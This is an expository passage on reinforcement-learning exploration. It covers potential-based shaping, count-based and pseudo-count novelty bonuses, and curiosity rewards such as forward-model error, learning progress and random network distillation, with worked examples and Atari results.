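Shaping can affect an agent's behaviour even though it preserves the ranking of policies, because the shaping rewards cancel only over a complete return. An agent that plans H steps ahead adds up only H rewards, so the term γᴴΦ(s_H) stays in its sum. That term depends on where the plan ends, and the agent can use it to identify which of two short plans leads to a better state.

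In a corridor with a goal at one end, suppose that stepping into the goal earns 1 and ends the task, and that γ is 0.9. The best possible return from d steps away is 0.9^(d−1), so the true values at distances 4, 5 and 6 are about 0.729, 0.656 and 0.590. An agent at distance 5 that plans only one step ahead can't tell which direction is better from the objective reward alone. If the potential equals the true value, a step to distance 4 earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.656 = 0, and a step to distance 6 earns 0.9 × 0.590 − 0.656, or about −0.125. The same holds all along the corridor, so the agent can take the shortest route to the goal by planning one step ahead.

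Chess programs have long used the same trick under another name. In 1950, Claude Shannon proposed that a program should search a few moves ahead and then add an estimate of how good the resulting position is. Researchers call this a leaf-evaluation heuristic, because the planner applies it at the tips, or leaves, of its tree of possible futures. In 2011, Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, proved that it is equivalent to potential-based shaping. With shaping, a planner that looks H steps ahead computes

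$$R_0+\gamma R_1+\dots+\gamma^{H-1}R_{H-1}+\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)-\Phi(s_0)$$

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the objective rewards. Everything except the last term is what a planner with the leaf estimate Φ would compute, and the last term is the same for every plan. In the planners they studied, the two methods lead to identical behaviour. If Φ is the true value and the planner averages correctly over everything that could happen, a short look-ahead costs the agent nothing.

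In practice, designers have to approximate the potential, because anyone who knew the true values would already have solved the task. Ng and colleagues give methods for building an approximation from the distance to the goal or from the subgoals reached. A rough approximation can be enough. In the corridor, an agent that looks one step ahead only needs the potential to rise towards the goal, even if the numbers are wrong. When actions can have several outcomes, the sizes of the differences in potential also matter, because the agent has to weigh good outcomes against bad ones.

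However, a bad potential can still trap a short-sighted agent. Suppose the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and a dead end lies just across a wall from the goal. The theorem guarantees that the best policy is still to walk round the wall. But an agent that looks only one step ahead goes into the dead end and stays there, because every way out lowers the potential. With the objective reward alone, it would have wandered at random and eventually reached the goal.

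### Better starting estimates for a learner

For agents that learn, potential-based shaping amounts to a set of first guesses. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaped reward. The other receives only the objective reward, but every entry in its table starts higher by Φ(s). Suppose both have the same experience. The first agent changes its entry in proportion to the error

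$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

Grouping each potential with the entry for the same state gives

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')\big]-\big[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\big]$$

This is the second agent's error, so both tables change by the same amount at every update, and their entries for a state always differ by exactly Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in the state, so it does not affect which action has the highest entry. An agent that picks the highest entry, with or without ε-greedy exploration, behaves the same with either table.

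Wiewiora concludes that a designer whose agent stores its values in a table should initialise the table with the potentials instead of shaping the reward. Shaping is still useful where there is no table, as in tasks with continuous states. The equivalence also depends on a fixed potential, since a designer cannot initialise the table with values that are not yet known.

The starting estimates can greatly affect how long the search takes. Suppose the potential equals the true value in the original lock, where a wrong press ends the attempt. The designer can work out this value from the number of positions without knowing the code. A correct press leaves its entry unchanged, because the estimate was already right, while a wrong press lowers its entry by 10%. An agent that always takes the action with the highest entry will therefore press the other button next time. It searches as if it remembered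 its failures, and opens the lock by the 21st attempt instead of after about a million.

Wiewiora cites a more general, earlier result by Koenig and Simmons on tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. When the initial estimates are below the true values, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, estimates that start high enough reduce this to polynomial time, because the agent tries an action, lowers its estimate, and moves on to one whose estimate is still high. A potential that is too low along the right route has the opposite effect, because the agent has little reason to go there.

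Potentials that are too high also slow learning, because the agent has to unlearn them. Suppose a room has no reward in it, but its potential is 10. In the equivalent table, the entry for staying in the room starts at 10. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the entry is multiplied by 0.999 each time the agent stays, as long as it remains the highest for that room. It takes about 2,300 repetitions to fall to 1. From a starting value of 1,000, it takes about 6,900. A larger potential always takes longer to unlearn, with no upper limit. In principle, a poor potential leaves the best policy unchanged and, as Hounwanou and colleagues write, "can only slow learning", but the delay can easily exceed the agent's lifetime.

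Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, analyse how much experience approximate knowledge of values can save. They start with an algorithm that explores using novelty bonuses and give it an estimate of each state's value that is accurate to within a constant factor. The algorithm uses this estimate to scale the bonuses and to limit its own value estimates. It can then largely avoid regions that even an optimistic reading of the estimate rules out, and the bound on the experience it needs becomes smaller. Because the estimate also goes into the exploration bonus, the result does not imply that adding a potential-based reward to any learner will save as much.

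### Limits that a potential cannot overcome

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, so it does not help an agent that already finds the best policy it can represent. Suppose a robot cannot tell two rooms apart and has to act the same way in both. Its best compromise under the objective reward is still its best after potential-based shaping is added.

Potential-based shaping also cannot correct for a faulty model when the planner has unlimited look-ahead. The payments cancel along every path, whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the paths, so the planner ranks its plans in the same order with or without shaping. The bird that could not see the worm was such a planner. Giving each square a potential would not have stopped it from returning to where it had last eaten, whatever potentials the designer chose. The recency reward did stop it, because the total it added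 differed from plan to plan.

The case is less clear for coarse value estimates. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may help an agent with a restricted representation of states, since the potential can be any function of the full state. If the potential is close to the true value, the agent only has to learn the remaining differences, which may be small enough for a crude formula to capture.

Sorg and colleagues looked for planners for which a general reward function would do better than any potential. They reasoned that a potential affects a plan only through the state where the plan ends, while a general reward can also depend on the route. The right potential completely corrects a short look-ahead, so this difference should matter only when the planner also makes errors along the way.

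Practical planners do make such errors, because they cannot consider every possible outcome. Sparse Sampling, one of the planners tested, randomly draws a few possible outcomes for each action. This makes its estimates noisy, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Another, UCT, simulates a limited number of whole plans and concentrates on the actions that have done well so far. Its early simulations include many poor actions, which lower its estimates of good plans.

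The first test was a maze on a 5 × 5 grid with eight pits. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the opposite corner, and falling into a pit sent it back to the start. In the tests of Sparse Sampling, one move in five went sideways. Each agent adjusted its own reward by a gradient method, as some of Bratman's two-layer agents did. With two sampled outcomes per action, agents with general rewards came close to optimal behaviour at every look-ahead tested and beat those with learned potentials. Even with the true values, an agent that looked one step ahead did better than one that looked three steps ahead, where sampling errors could accumulate more.

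In a version of the maze where moves never failed, UCT with a look-ahead of five steps also did better with a potential learned for it than with the true values. So when a planner has several faults, the most accurate potential is not necessarily the most useful one.

In the maze, the general reward had a separate number for every combination of state, action and next state, while the potential had only one per state, so part of the advantage could have come from having more numbers to adjust. Sorg's dissertation removes this difference in a further test on Othello, where both kinds of reward use the same 64 features, one for each square of the board. The potential-based version rewards the change in estimated worth between successive positions, while the general version rewards the estimated worth of each position reached.

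In Othello, the general reward's advantage depended on how far the agent looked ahead. The agents played against a fixed opponent that used UCT with the objective reward and the same look-ahead. With a look-ahead of two moves, the general reward had no advantage. With 16 moves, it beat every leaf evaluation tested. With 32, it was not significantly better than the best leaf evaluation found during training. Sorg suggests that with only 100 simulated games per decision, plans of that length produced errors too large for either method to correct. The general reward therefore has an advantage in some planners, but only under conditions that a designer has to find by experiment. The designer also gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, and has to check the objective return to see whether the reward is doing harm.

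### Points for people who plan too short

People also tend to favour immediate rewards over later ones. Lieder and colleagues (2019) tried to offset this in *Cognitive prostheses for goal achievement* by awarding points calculated from the long-term value of each choice.

Suppose someone has five evenings left to write a report that needs five evenings of work. Finishing it is worth 10, each evening of work is worth −1, and each evening off is worth 0.5. The best possible total is 10 − 5 = 5. After an evening of work, the best remaining total is 6. After an evening off, the report can no longer be finished, so the best remaining total is 2, from four more evenings off. If the potential is the best total still available, with no discounting, working earns 6 − 5 = 1 point and taking the evening off loses 5 − 2 = 3. Adding these points to the evening's own value gives 0 for working and −2.5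 for taking the evening off. A person who thinks only about tonight would therefore work, whereas without the points they would take the evening off, because 0.5 is more than −1.

Because the points come from a potential function, someone who plans perfectly would choose to work whether or not the points were offered. Lieder and colleagues ran four experiments, each more realistic than the one before. They report that the points helped people make better decisions faster, procrastinate less, finish work on time and spend less time on unimportant tasks.

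To calculate the points, a computer must first work out the best plan. The method therefore suits decisions whose options and consequences are known well enough to model, but where the person struggles to think far enough ahead or to act on the result. The computer could instead recommend the best action, but points leave the choice with the person and show how much worse each alternative would be.

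## Novelty bonuses based on counting visits

The agent with high starting estimates, which opens the lock by the 21st attempt, assumes an action is good until it has tried it. Researchers call this rule optimism in the face of uncertainty. If the action is good, the agent collects the reward; otherwise, it learns that the action is bad and stops choosing it.

High starting estimates are a crude form of optimism when outcomes are partly random, because a few unlucky results can erase them. A more careful agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state and adds a novelty bonus that shrinks as the count n grows. The main question is how fast the bonus should shrink.

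### Two bonuses and their guarantees

In the simplest case, a player chooses among slot machines, each with an unknown average payout. For each machine, the player works out a range that probably contains that average. An optimistic player chooses the machine whose range has the highest upper end. If that range is narrow, the machine must be close to the best one, and if it is wide, playing the machine will narrow it. After n plays of a machine, the width of its range is proportional to 1/√n.

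Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, extend this idea to tasks with many states. Their agent plans with

$$Q(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

where R̂ is the average reward so far, T̂ is the estimated chance of each next state, and β sets the size of the bonus. An action the agent has never tried gets the value 1/(1−γ), the most that any policy could earn if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Since the bonus is part of the planning equation, its value carries back to earlier states. The agent will take ten familiar steps to reach one unfamiliar action, which ε-greedy exploration almost never does.

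Strehl and Littman prove that, with high probability, this agent's policy is within ε of the best possible on all but at most |S|²|A|/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Under the theorem, the bad steps can come at any time, since the agent may reach a new part of its world late in life.

The limit is polynomial but very loose. For the lock with 20 presses, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it is about 8 × 10¹⁷ steps, while random search needs only about two million presses. The guarantee becomes useful on longer locks. With 100 presses, the limit is about 2 × 10¹⁹ steps, and random search needs more than 10³⁰.

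Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, start from a different ideal, the Bayes-optimal agent. This agent assigns a probability to every way its environment might work and updates these probabilities after each step. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward over its remaining time, including the reward it could gain later by using what it learns, so it explores exactly as much as its beliefs and remaining time justify.

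Almost no agent has enough compute for this calculation, because the agent has to plan over every set of beliefs it might come to hold. In a world with five states and two actions, each step of a plan can branch ten ways, so a six-step plan has up to a million branches and a 20-step plan has up to 10²⁰.

Kolter and Ng's agent plans as if its beliefs will never change, and adds a bonus of β/(1+n) for what it might learn from each action in each state, where n is the number of times it has observed that action there. This is an ordinary planning problem, so the agent doesn't have to search the tree of possible future beliefs. The bonus can depend on a count because, after n observations of an action, one more changes the predicted probabilities of its outcomes by at most 2/(1+n) in total. If rewards are at most 1 and H steps remain, a bonus with β = 2H² is always large enough to cover what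 the new knowledge could be worth.

They prove that the agent is within ε of the Bayes-optimal agent on all but a polynomial number of steps. This number is smaller than Strehl and Littman's, but the standard is also different, because a Bayes-optimal agent may never find the best policy.

| With β = 1 | β/√n | β/(1+n) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus at n = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bonus at n = 100 | 0.1 | about 0.01 |
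| Standard of comparison | Best policy for the actual environment | Bayes-optimal agent |

The gap at n = 100 matters because the smaller bonus may not make up for an unlucky run of rewards. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, while another always gives 0.72. After 100 tries, the average for the first action is typically off by about 0.04. The chance that this average plus a bonus of 0.01 is below 0.72 is roughly one in five. If that happens, the agent switches to the second action and never goes back, because it learns nothing more about the first. With a bonus of 0.1, the chance of falling below 0.72 after 100 tries is well under 1%. Kolter and Ng prove that any bonus shrinking faster than 1/√n can fail permanently in some task, though the loss per step is small, here 0.03.

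The faster-shrinking bonus can still be the better choice. In a small test on a chain of five states, Kolter and Ng's agent earned more reward than Strehl and Littman's because it wasted less time exploring. Kolter and Ng say they did not intend the test as a rigorous evaluation. Both agents used β = 2.5, the best of many values tried, whereas Kolter and Ng's theorem requires β = 72 for this task. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) points out that tuning an algorithm this way can void its guarantee.

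### Counting when no state repeats

Both bonuses work only if states recur. An Atari game shows the agent a 210 × 160 pixel image, and the exact arrangement of figures on the screen may never appear again. Almost every state then has a count of 0, so the agent gets the same bonus everywhere and no guidance about where to go.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, solve this with a density model, a program that learns how probable each possible image is from the images it has seen. Let ρ be the probability that the model gives to an image x, and let ρ′ be the probability it gives to x after learning from one more sight of it. If the model were simply counting, x would have appeared N̂ times among n̂ images, so that

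$$\rho=\frac{\hat N}{\hat n},\qquad \rho'=\frac{\hat N+1}{\hat n+1}$$

Substituting n̂ = N̂/ρ into the second equation and solving for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

Suppose seeing an image once more raises the probability the model assigns to it from 0.02 to 0.03. The pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01, or about 1.9. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196, because the model had much less left to learn about the image. An image that the agent has never seen can also have a high pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones.

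Bellemare and colleagues checked the method on Freeway, a game where a chicken crosses a busy road. They made the agent alternate between waiting and walking upwards, for 250,000 frames each. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was close to zero the first time and then grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different positions each time. The pseudo-counts were much smaller than the true counts, so they are better for comparing situations than for counting visits.

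*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes that the theory behind the method requires the density model to learn more slowly over time. If every observation instead moves the model's probabilities 1% of the way towards the latest observation, the formula gives N̂ = 99ρ. An image that makes up 2% of the agent's experience then keeps a pseudo-count of about 2 however often it appears, so its bonus never fades.

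A simpler method is to use a hash function, which turns each state into a short code, and count codes instead of states. For example, a designer could divide the screen into 16 patches and record only whether each is light or dark. That gives 65,536 possible codes, few enough for a table, and all images with the same code share a count. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises work by Tang and colleagues, who proposed this kind of bonus and tried both simple hash functions and a learned one on Atari games and continuous control tasks.

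### Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a pyramid of rooms full of traps. The first of the game's three levels has 24 rooms. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, scored 0 after 200 million frames of ε-greedy exploration.

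Bellemare and colleagues trained a variant of DQN on the game with a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for something entirely new and about 0.004 at a pseudo-count of 196. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms, compared with two for the same agent without it. With the bonus, the average score was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, higher than any previously reported. Their ordinary DQN baseline averaged 0.02 after 200 million frames.

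Both versions of the agent, with and without the bonus, also learned partly from the full return of each attempt, which carries credit back faster than one-step updates. When the full returns were removed, the agent with the bonus still explored more than the other, but its performance soon collapsed because the network could not maintain good value estimates.

The researchers also added the bonus to A3C, an algorithm that learns a policy and value estimates separately, and trained it on 60 games. On Montezuma's Revenge, when each lost life counted as the end of an attempt, A3C averaged 0.06 points without the bonus and 143 with it. When attempts continued after a lost life, the version with the bonus averaged 1,127 points. With the bonus, A3C failed to do much better than random play in 10 of the 60 games, down from 15.

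In some games, however, the bonus lowered the average score, from 32,613 to 15,077 in H.E.R.O. and from 34,363 to 8,706 in Up and Down. When ordinary exploration is already enough for a game, the bonus can draw the agent away from scoring.

In a further comparison on the Atari games, a bonus of 1/√N̂ did better than no bonus after 200 million frames, while 1/N̂, which shrinks faster, performed poorly. Bellemare and colleagues suspect that 1/N̂ drops too abruptly, but say this needs more experiments. By contrast, Kolter and Ng found that the faster-shrinking bonus did better on their chain. A neural network learns much more slowly than an agent with a table of five states, so it may need the bonus to last longer.

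### Novelty within an episode

Even a slowly shrinking bonus can disappear too soon. To reach the twentieth room of a pyramid, an agent has to cross rooms it has already visited. If the bonus for those rooms fades before the agent has found what lies beyond them, it has no incentive to return. The density model also learns faster than the value network, so a place can stop counting as new before the network has learned how to get there.

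Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, address this by also measuring novelty within each episode, meaning one attempt at the game. Their agent starts every episode with an empty memory and stores a short description f(x) of each screen x it sees. The episodic bonus is

$$r^{\text{episodic}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(f(x))}}$$

where n is a soft count that adds up how similar the current description is to its nearest neighbours in memory. A screen that closely matches nine stored ones earns about 1/3. In the next episode, the same screen is new again, however many thousands of times the agent has seen it before. The agent therefore does best by visiting as many different places as it can in each episode, including familiar rooms on the way to unfamiliar ones.

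The agent multiplies this episodic bonus by a factor between 1 and 5 that reflects novelty across all episodes. The factor comes from random network distillation, which measures novelty by prediction error. As a place becomes familiar, the factor falls to 1, but the episodic bonus remains.

The recency reward that Sorg and colleagues gave their worm-eating bird has a similar effect, since it recovers with time.

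Another problem with a bonus that never fades is that an agent maximising it will keep exploring when it should be scoring. Badia and colleagues train one network to represent a family of policies, each with a different weight on the bonus. One policy has a weight of 0, so it pursues only the game's own reward, but it still learns from everything the others find. The designer can turn exploration off by running that policy.

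The agent's median score across the standard set of 57 Atari games was 1,344% of human performance, on a scale where 0% usually means random play. It averaged 8,400 points in Pitfall!, where no earlier agent had scored above zero without human demonstrations or hand-crafted features. Bellemare and colleagues' bonus had lowered A3C's average there from −9 to −156.

Agent57, which Badia and colleagues at DeepMind published later in 2020, learns during training which policy in the family to use. It was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 games, but it needed nearly 80 billion frames. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Kapturowski and colleagues reached the same standard with about one two-hundredth of that experience. The agent that Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues describe in *First return, then explore* (2021) stores the situations it has reached, returns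 to one it has seldom visited, and explores from there. The count therefore determines where the search resumes instead of adding to the reward. This agent surpassed previous results on all the hard-exploration Atari games. Researchers have since applied count-like bonuses to language models.

### Where counting breaks down

A visit count doesn't measure whether a place is worth exploring. Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with a thousand unvisited storerooms and one unvisited corridor that leads to the customer. The robot gets the same bonus for each storeroom as for the corridor, so it may inspect hundreds of storerooms first. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* observes that algorithms with polynomial guarantees often explore too much in this way and earn little reward for long periods. An agent with a rough estimate of where the reward is can avoid some of this exploration,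 as in the method of Gupta and colleagues.

Count-based bonuses also depend on which states the agent treats as the same. In Montezuma's Revenge, picking up a key changes only a small part of the screen, but it determines which doors the player can open. A hash that divides the screen into a few coarse patches may give the same code with and without the key, so the agent earns no bonus for carrying the key into a familiar room. A finer hash would separate the two cases, but it would also separate screens that differ only in a creature's position, so the counts would again be close to 0 everywhere. Density models have the same difficulty. Bellemare and colleagues say that they "did not address the question of *where* the generalization comes from".

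Badia and colleagues built a maze to show how badly counting screens can fail. Each piece of wall changes colour at random at every step, so the agent is unlikely to see the same screen twice. An agent that counted screens could therefore keep collecting bonuses by moving back and forth between two squares.

To deal with this, they train the descriptions that the agent stores. A network takes two successive screens and predicts which action the agent took between them. This prediction requires the agent's position but not the colours of the walls, so training encourages the network to keep the position in its description but not the colours.

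This filter is based on the judgement that what matters is whatever the agent's own actions change from one step to the next. It suits a maze with flashing walls. But in a game where a gate opens and closes on a timer, the gate's state may not help predict the agent's last action, so the description can leave it out. The agent would then earn no extra bonus for reaching the gate while it is open.

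## Curiosity as reward for prediction error and learning progress

An agent can also judge how familiar a situation is by trying to predict it. A prediction-error reward, which researchers usually call curiosity, is an intrinsic reward equal to the error in the agent's prediction of its next observation. It is high where the agent has little experience and falls as the agent's model improves.

Rewarding prediction error can waste less exploration than rewarding low visit counts. If the delivery robot's thousand storerooms look alike, a model that has learned from the first twenty can predict the next one, so the robot earns little for entering it. The corridor to the customer looks different, so entering it still earns a high reward.

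However, more experience does not correct every prediction error. The bird in the Dark Room had a model that could not represent the room, and the best internal reward Sorg and colleagues found for it penalised prediction errors. Curiosity helps only where the agent can learn from its errors, and the methods differ mainly in how they try to ensure this.

### The error of a forward model

A forward model takes the current state and an action, and predicts the next state. As a forerunner of artificial curiosity, Barto mentions Lenat's AM, a program from 1976 that guided its search with heuristic definitions of what was interesting. In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed using the errors of a learned model instead:

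$$r_t=\|\hat s_{t+1}-s_{t+1}\|^2$$

Here ŝ is the predicted state, and the bars stand for the sum of squared differences between the numbers that describe the two states. On the lock, the model cannot predict what a button will do until the agent has tried it a few times. Once the model can predict the result, the reward for that press disappears. The agent then gets a reward only for pressing untried buttons, so it searches much as it would with a novelty bonus.

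This is harder when the states are images. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) adds a forward-model bonus to DQN and tests it on 14 Atari games. In one game, the model predicted poorly what happened when the player resurfaced, so the agent earned a high bonus there and learned to resurface at the right time. In Q\*bert, the bonus lowered the score because the model could not adapt quickly to a dramatic change in the environment, and almost every state then earned about the same bonus.

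Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can never predict where each leaf will be, so it stays curious about them, although they make no difference to anything it does. Their solution is to predict a short description φ(s) of each image instead of its pixels. They train the descriptions as Badia and colleagues later did, by predicting the agent's action from two successive ones, so φ tends to drop the leaves. A forward model f then predicts the next description, and its error is the reward:

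$$r_t=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|f(\phi(s_t),a_t)-\phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

where η sets the size of the reward.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a 3D maze of nine rooms, where the agent earned a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. They trained the agent with the A3C algorithm, using three runs per setting. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, A3C alone never learned to find it, but A3C with curiosity about either pixels or descriptions did. From 350 steps away, only A3C with curiosity about descriptions learned to find the vest, in two of the three runs.

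The researchers then replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The agent with descriptions still reached a perfect score from 270 steps away, while the one that predicted pixels struggled. When the researchers used random numbers as the extra reward, no agent found the vest.

They also wanted the descriptions to include things that the agent cannot control but can be affected by, such as a car driven by someone else. The training does not ensure this, because the car, like the gate on a timer, may not help predict the agent's last action.

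In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on curiosity alone crossed about 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying early kept it in places it could already predict. It never got past a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump.

The curiosity reward can also run out. The policy trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training, but only 98 after more training there on curiosity alone. The agent had reached a point it could not pass and everything before that point had become predictable, so it received almost no reward and its policy got worse.

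### Playing without the score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, 2018) trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with forward-model error as the only reward. The agents saw neither the score nor any signal that an attempt had ended. The researchers removed the end signal because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, a reward of 1 for every step spent alive is enough to produce a high score.

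The agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games when their descriptions were trained to predict actions, and in 70% when the descriptions came from a network with fixed random weights. Predicting pixels worked badly everywhere. Burda and colleagues suggest that random descriptions work well because they stay the same throughout training, which gives the forward model a stable target.

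In Breakout, hitting more bricks produces more complicated patterns, which are harder to predict, so the curious agent scored points as a by-product. It also avoided losing its last life, because losing it brought back the familiar full wall. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies eventually became so long that the game software malfunctioned.

Burda and colleagues think that curiosity matches the score so often because game designers lead players through new situations as they make progress. This makes games a favourable test, yet in some, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could still do worse than random play. In a warehouse or a kitchen, no designer has arranged for new situations to coincide with useful work.

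### The noisy television

A thought experiment about a television that shows random images illustrates the best-known weakness of prediction-error rewards. Each press of a button brings up one of ten equally likely images. Each image is represented by ten numbers, with a 1 in its own place and 0s elsewhere. The best possible prediction is 0.1 in every place, and its squared error is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9, whichever image appears.

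An agent that keeps pressing the button therefore earns 0.9 per step forever, a return of 90 when γ is 0.99. Even if the designer multiplies the curiosity reward by 0.01, the television has a return of 0.9, while a reward of 1 for finishing a task in 20 steps has a return of 0.83.

Burda and colleagues tested this television in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 in the room furthest from the start. Before they added the television, an agent without curiosity never found the goal, while a curious agent usually learned to reach it every time. When they added the television and an action that changed the channel at random, curious agents learned far more slowly, although some learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

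The television also slowed agents that used action-predicting descriptions, although such descriptions had handled white noise in the earlier maze. This is probably because the white noise was unrelated to the agent's actions, whereas a new picture on the television shows that the agent has changed the channel. Describing the picture therefore helps the network predict the action.

### Rewarding improvement in the model

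Schmidhuber also proposed a remedy in 1991, which is to reward the agent for learning progress, meaning the improvement in its model:

$$r_t=e_{\text{before}}-e_{\text{after}}$$

Here e is the model's expected error in a situation, taken before and after the model learns from the latest observation. Suppose the model assigns each television image a probability equal to its share of the images seen so far. After n images, the model's expected squared error is 0.9(1 + 1/n), and learning from the next image lowers it by 0.9/(n(n+1)).

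| Images seen | Expected prediction error | Learning progress from the next image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.909 | 0.00009 |
| 1,000 | 0.9009 | 0.0000009 |

After the first image, the total progress the agent can make on the television is 0.9. A prediction-error reward gives the agent more than 0.9 per image on average.

Learning progress is hard to measure because the agent observes individual errors, not the expected error. If errors in some situation have a standard deviation of 0.3, the averages of two batches of 100 typically differ by about 0.04 by chance. An agent rewarded whenever its measured error fell, but not penalized when it rose, could collect rewards from these fluctuations forever. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

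In *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Oudeyer (2018) reviews learning progress as an explanation of curiosity in people and describes robot experiments on how curiosity can give a learner its own curriculum. He argues that ignoring rewards and building varied skills can be efficient when rewards are rare or misleading.

Information gain is a related reward that measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs:

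$$r_t=\sum_m p(m\mid h_{t+1})\,\log_2\frac{p(m\mid h_{t+1})}{p(m\mid h_t)}$$

Each m is one way the environment might work, and p(m | h) is the probability the agent gives it after the history h. At a new position on the lock, the agent gives each button a 50% chance of being correct. Pressing either one reveals which is correct and earns log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, and pressing again earns nothing. Learning the whole code earns 20 bits. Watching the television earns nothing once the agent is sure that all ten images are equally likely, even though it still can't predict the next one.

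For a neural network, the agent can only approximate this calculation, as VIME does. Pathak and colleagues compared their method with VIME in the version of the maze with the vest 270 steps away. VIME averaged 46%, compared with 26% for the same learning algorithm without it, while A3C with their curiosity reward reached 100%. The two methods used different learning algorithms, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to the reward alone.

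Both rewards can also encourage learning that is useless for the task, and better measurement would not solve this. For example, a robot meant to deliver parcels in a library could instead keep improving its model, and earning reward, by memorising telephone directories.

Some intrinsic rewards depend on control instead of knowledge. Empowerment measures how much the agent's choice of action determines what happens next. If outcomes are deterministic, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, so a square with four possible next squares has 2 bits and one with two has 1 bit. A television that the agent can't affect adds none. In skill discovery, the agent learns a set of policies and earns a reward when an observer could tell which policy it is using from the states it reaches. Control is no more tied to the task than novelty is. An agent rewarded only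 for empowerment would tend to avoid dead ends, even though the bird in the three corridors finds its worms there.

### Predicting a random network

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) return to prediction error as a reward but change what the agent predicts. They list four causes of error, of which only one, too few similar examples, indicates novelty. The other three are randomness in the thing predicted, a model that is too limited or lacks information, and training that fails to find the best predictions.

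Their method removes randomness and model limits as causes. One network f, the target, has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen x into a list of numbers. A second network f̂ learns to reproduce those numbers, and its error is the reward:

$$r_t=\|\hat f(x_t)-f(x_t)\|^2$$

The numbers have no meaning and only identify the screen. The same screen always produces the same numbers, so the target has no randomness, and the second network can represent it. Neural networks predict better on examples like those they have trained on, so the error is low for familiar screens and high for new ones. On the television with ten images, the network learns ten sets of numbers and the reward fades. If the television shows static, every image is new, and the reward fades only to the extent that the network can generalise from one burst of static to another.

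Burda and colleagues tested the principle on images of handwritten digits. They trained the second network on many zeros and varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of that digit they included, the smaller the network's error on new ones. This also partly answers the objection that the network might learn to copy the target perfectly, leaving no error even on new inputs. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) nevertheless lists the fading reward as one of the method's two serious drawbacks, the other being its dependence on how the designer initialises the random network. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's output from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to calculate how the bonus shrinks. The calculation assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which may not hold for similar states.

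The intrinsic reward and the game score also need different treatment when a game ends. Suppose an agent can reach a secret room only by a risky jump. If its returns exclude everything after "game over", it may never try the jump, even though it could explore the room on a later attempt. The researchers therefore let the intrinsic return continue across attempts. If the score return also continued, the agent could collect an early reward, lose on purpose, and repeat. So they estimate the two returns separately and add the estimates.

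They trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, for up to 1.97 billion frames in most experiments:

| Game | PPO alone | With forward-model error | With random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
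| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

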